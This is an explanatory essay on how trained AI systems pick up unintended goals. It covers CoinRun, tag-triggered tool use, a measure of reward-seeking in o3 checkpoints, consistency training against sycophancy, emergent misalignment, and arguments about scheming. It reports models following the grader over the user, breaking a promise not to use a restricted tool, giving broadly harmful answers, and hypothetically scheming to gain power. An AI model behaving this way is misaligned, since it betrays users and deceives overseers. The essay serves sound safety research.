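In the best-known case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level.

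When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The coin still had some influence, because the agents missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would. The researchers estimated how often such an agent would run into the coin by accident by treating the coin as invisible.

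Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares, up to 20%, reduced it further. Even in the 2% setting, fewer than 2% of levels were true counterexamples, because running right still earned the reward when the randomly placed coin lay in the agent's path.

A similar remedy worked less well in a maze game where agents had to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, they learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept using the location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still brings an agent within a few squares of the cheese, whereas a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of the level.

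Moving the coin separates it from its usual location but doesn't show whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. When agents were able to pass through the wall, they kept going right in all 114 trials. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no significant difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different cues from the same rewards, and neither relied on the coin.

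Other agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they went to the gem 89% of the time, so they followed colour over shape, as networks did in many image tests. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

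Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Keys fit the second description, since an agent finds a key before it can open a chest. But the researchers did not measure how simple any of these cues are. The CoinRun results show that agents prefer one of two confounded cues and that a few counterexamples can change the preference, but they do not explain why agents have it.

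### A tag that triggers a web search

A shortcut can affect an intermediate decision without changing the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward if its final answer was right. In each training run, they added one irrelevant tag to all the factual questions, which usually benefit from a search. They then added the same tag to maths problems, which don't need one. The table shows how often the trained models searched.

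| Tag | Difficult maths: with tag / without | School maths: with tag / without |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |
| Request to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |

Adding a tag raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in models trained without tags, so the models trained with tags had learned the shortcut from that training. Even so, most tagged maths problems did not trigger a search, and the type of question still had more influence than the tag.

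The reverse arrangement had little effect. The researchers put tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the maths problems. On factual questions, these tags raised the use of Python by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in models trained without them.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. Over 30 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved on maths. A tag may become linked to a tool only if the model is learning to use that tool well. When they put the programming tags on the factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the tag seems to matter too.

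These conclusions are tentative, because the model learned only one of the two tasks and the researchers trained it once per condition. Searching and programming also differ in other ways that could explain the result. The effect of meaning is consistent with the role of extractability in fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with rewards, because a model that already associates an index label with searching has less to learn. But the association alone was not enough to change the model's behaviour. Before training, the tags raised the search rate by at most 0.4 points.

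The researchers also varied the share of tagged questions that were factual. The request to mark the final answer raised the search rate on the difficult maths problems by 21.7 points when this share was 100% and by 11.7 points at 80%. The effect disappeared at 70%. Each share had only one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the shortcut clearly persisted despite far more counterexamples than in CoinRun.

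This may be because the mistakes have different consequences. An agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, whereas a model that searches needlessly can ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a counterexample puts little pressure on it to give up the shortcut. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, searches on tagged maths problems fell to 0.3% or less. The figures with this penalty cover only maths problems, so they do not show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

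### Following the grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader is whatever scores the model's responses. It usually rewards what the user wants, so a model could learn to follow either the user or the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) calls a model that follows the grader a reward-seeker.

They give an example from a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Such prompts are an unreliable test, though, because a model may discount the information in them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader.

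They fine-tuned the model on invented articles and textbook passages, written as if a certain claim were true. One copy of the model read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and that another authority prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

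Here rate_f is how often the model's output has feature f, in this case list comprehensions. G_f means the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means the other authority prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. A gap of zero could mean the model ignores both or gives them equal weight.

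The opposing authority is necessary because a single claim would not show why the model's behaviour changed. A model that reads only that graders like list comprehensions might use them more because it infers that users like them too, or just because it has read about them so often.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the test to several checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones on some, but not all, of the coding and alignment tasks. When neither authority was a grader, the gap stayed fairly flat and near zero, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

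Honesty changed in a similar way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. What the model had read about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave the same result.

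The researchers checked the measure on models whose preferences they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its graders. Its grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose far less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood judged to have learned the habit less thoroughly. The measure therefore seems to track a real difference, but the original model's gap of 33 shows that a model can have a positive gap without this kind of training.

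Predictivity is one possible explanation for the trend in o3. The grader's preferences determine the reward and so predict it perfectly, whereas the user's wishes, the intended cue, fail to predict it whenever the grader makes a mistake. As in the description-length account, more training would then favour the grader's preferences even if they were the harder cue to learn. Varying the grader's error rate would test this explanation directly, but the experiment did not do so.

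### Learning to ignore a suggestion

Assistants often change their answers when a user writes something like "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training is meant to prevent this by teaching a model to respond the same way with and without the suggestion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of the method on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One trains the model's output to match the answers it gives to the plain question. Two others match its internal activity or attention patterns, and the last uses rewards to match how often the model gives the suggested answer.

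All four training methods made the models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that a user suggested, but also less likely to accept a correct one. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly by itself and added either a correct suggestion or a wrong one. Before the training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. The training reduced both rates by about the same amount, and the difference between the two drops ranged from −2 to 7 percentage points across the methods.

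This would be expected from the training data, which contained many reasons to ignore suggestions but few to judge whether they were correct. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions in the training set were correct. Even for those, the target was the answer the model gave without the suggestion, and for Gemma this target disagreed with the correct suggestion in 144 cases.

One variant used the correct answers to choose better targets. It kept a target that was right, replaced a wrong target if the suggestion was right, and dropped the other examples. On Gemma this weakened the effect on wrong suggestions without making the model selective, possibly because a bare suggestion contains no evidence. Good suggestions can then be separated from bad ones only with information the model already has about the question, and it has little for the questions it gets wrong. This problem may be avoidable. Gupta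 and colleagues cite a study in which models were rewarded for correct answers and given suggestions that were right half the time, and the models still benefited from the correct suggestions.

The training set was also confounded, much as in CoinRun. Every suggestion came before the question, so "ignore suggestions" and "ignore suggestions at the start" fitted the data equally well. When the suggestion came first in test questions, the four methods removed 80–100% of the errors it had caused. When it came after the answer options, the two methods that match internal activity and attention removed only 14–28%. The reward-based version on Llama depended least on position.

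When the position varied in training, the output-matching method also worked at the end of the prompt, though on Llama its effect at the start fell by half.

Consistency training also left in place the small set of attention heads that carries the suggestion to the answer. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of these heads with the values they had when the prompt contained no suggestion. This corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while doing the same to random heads corrected at most 12%. After training, the heads usually carried less influence from the suggestion to the answer when the suggestion came first.

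### Narrow and broad harmful advice

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers in general or only on medical topics. A training set containing only medical questions fits both rules. Models often learn the broad rule, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the discovery became public found the result highly unexpected.

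In the 2025 research update *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues examined why training on narrowly harmful data can make a model broadly misaligned. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general questions. When they mixed in good advice on other topics, the model still became broadly misaligned even if only a sixth of the examples were bad. With a smaller share of bad examples, it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broader misalignment well.

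The researchers obtained a narrow model by penalising any change in its output on non-medical questions. It gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general test questions. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, although ordinary training did not produce it.

They then compared the narrow and broad solutions on two measures. One was efficiency, which they defined as reaching a low loss with a small change in the parameters. To measure it, they scaled each solution's parameter changes up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower loss and usually needed a smaller change to do so.

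Stability is how well a solution withstands random disturbance. If x is the change that fine-tuning made to the parameters, and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy.

With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. If x and y have the same length, x′ has that length too, so the test changes the solution's direction but not its size. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level. The narrow model also became broad when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training.

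These measures are related to simplicity but not identical to it. A solution that tolerates noise occupies a larger region of parameter space, and training favours larger regions according to the volume argument. Such a solution also takes fewer bits to specify, because its parameters need less precision. Efficiency resembles a short description relative to the pre-trained model, because a small parameter change stays close to that model. But neither measure counts bits, and both depend on the pre-trained model. Measuring the change in the model's output reverses the order, because the broad solution changed it about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions.

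The broad solution also had a lower loss, so an inductive bias may not be needed to explain the preference for it. One reply to the update suggests that the narrow rule needs a check for medical topics, which may sometimes fail. Suppose the narrow model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9 when the check works, but only 0.01 in the 5% of cases when it fails. Its average loss is then 0.48 bits, compared with 0.32 bits for a broad model that always gives the word a probability of 0.8.

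Another commenter objects that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the check should rarely fail. The check might still work badly early in training, which would give the broad rule an early advantage. The comparison is also confounded, because the narrow solution had to satisfy the penalty as well as fit the medical data, which could have raised its loss. The return to the broad rule after the penalty ended is stronger evidence, because the same objective then applied to both solutions.

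The wider evidence is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set. They found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere, which suggests that the preference for the broad rule does not depend on one way of training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the broad effect but found it sensitive to superficial properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

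### Simplicity applied to goals

Several writers have used simplicity to predict what goals an advanced AI system would acquire. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because that helps it gain power later. A schemer and a well-intentioned model would give the same answers in training, so the training data could not separate them. The writers disagree about which of the two the inductive bias would favour.

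In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of the model's algorithm when written as a program. Another, which he prefers, is parameter simplicity, meaning how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He also warns that using "simple" to mean merely "likely" is circular.

The simplicity argument for expecting scheming is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training can select the simplest one. A well-intentioned model, on this argument, needs a specific and perhaps complicated goal, such as being helpful and honest.

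Carlsmith thinks the advantage is real but probably very small. A capable schemer would also need to understand honesty, if only to imitate it. The two models would differ only in which of their concepts served as the goal, and specifying that concept takes little extra information. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, 50 bits could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Schemers may also need parameters for reasoning about when to pretend, which could cancel the advantage.

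Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, and by that standard 50 in a trillion is negligible. In the volume argument, however, a difference of 50 bits could mean odds of 10^15 to 1, whatever the size of the network. That argument gives only a maximum probability for each function, so these odds are not a forecast. But if the bias comes from volume, the share of the model's capacity is the wrong measure of how much the difference matters.

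A related argument, which does not appeal to simplicity, is that training would probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to good intentions. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right fails on the rest, but the network generalised. Counting functions is informative only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, and it is not.

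In the discussion below the essay, defenders of the counting argument reply that the count should give simple functions more weight, as the volume argument does. A count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it could still favour schemers if most of the weight falls on goals other than the intended one. A critic asks what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. The counting argument then becomes the simplicity argument, and its strength depends on how simplicity is measured.

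Belrose and Pope also doubt scheming because networks tend to learn slowly varying functions, while a schemer would have to change what it does dramatically in response to a subtle sign that nobody was checking its behaviour. The experiments with medical advice offer some support, because a rule that applied only under one condition was harder to learn than one that applied everywhere. But a small difference in the text can be a large difference inside a pre-trained model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, a short label triggered needless searches.

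Both sides can also cite CoinRun. One commenter notes that the agents could have learned some strange rule that matched the few randomised levels and failed elsewhere, but they learned to go to the coin. Another replies that this would not apply to a capable schemer. It would collect the coin in every training level whatever its real goal, so no training level would be a counterexample. The second commenter accepts that such scheming was far beyond the CoinRun agents.

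None of these measures may apply to traits such as scheming or honesty. "Inductive bias" usually refers to preferences at a much lower level, such as for low-frequency functions over high-frequency ones. A trait is a pattern across many situations, and nobody has worked out the Fourier frequency or program length of honesty. One response is to study traits directly, by training a model on a narrow task, measuring how its behaviour changes elsewhere, and testing which changes in training alter the result. The emergent misalignment experiments already do this. A theory built on them would need to agree with the results on simpler cues, but it could not be derived from those results alone.

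Measurements inside a model may help to connect the two levels. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal representations of the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. From these alone, they could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, without knowing whether misalignment is a simple trait.
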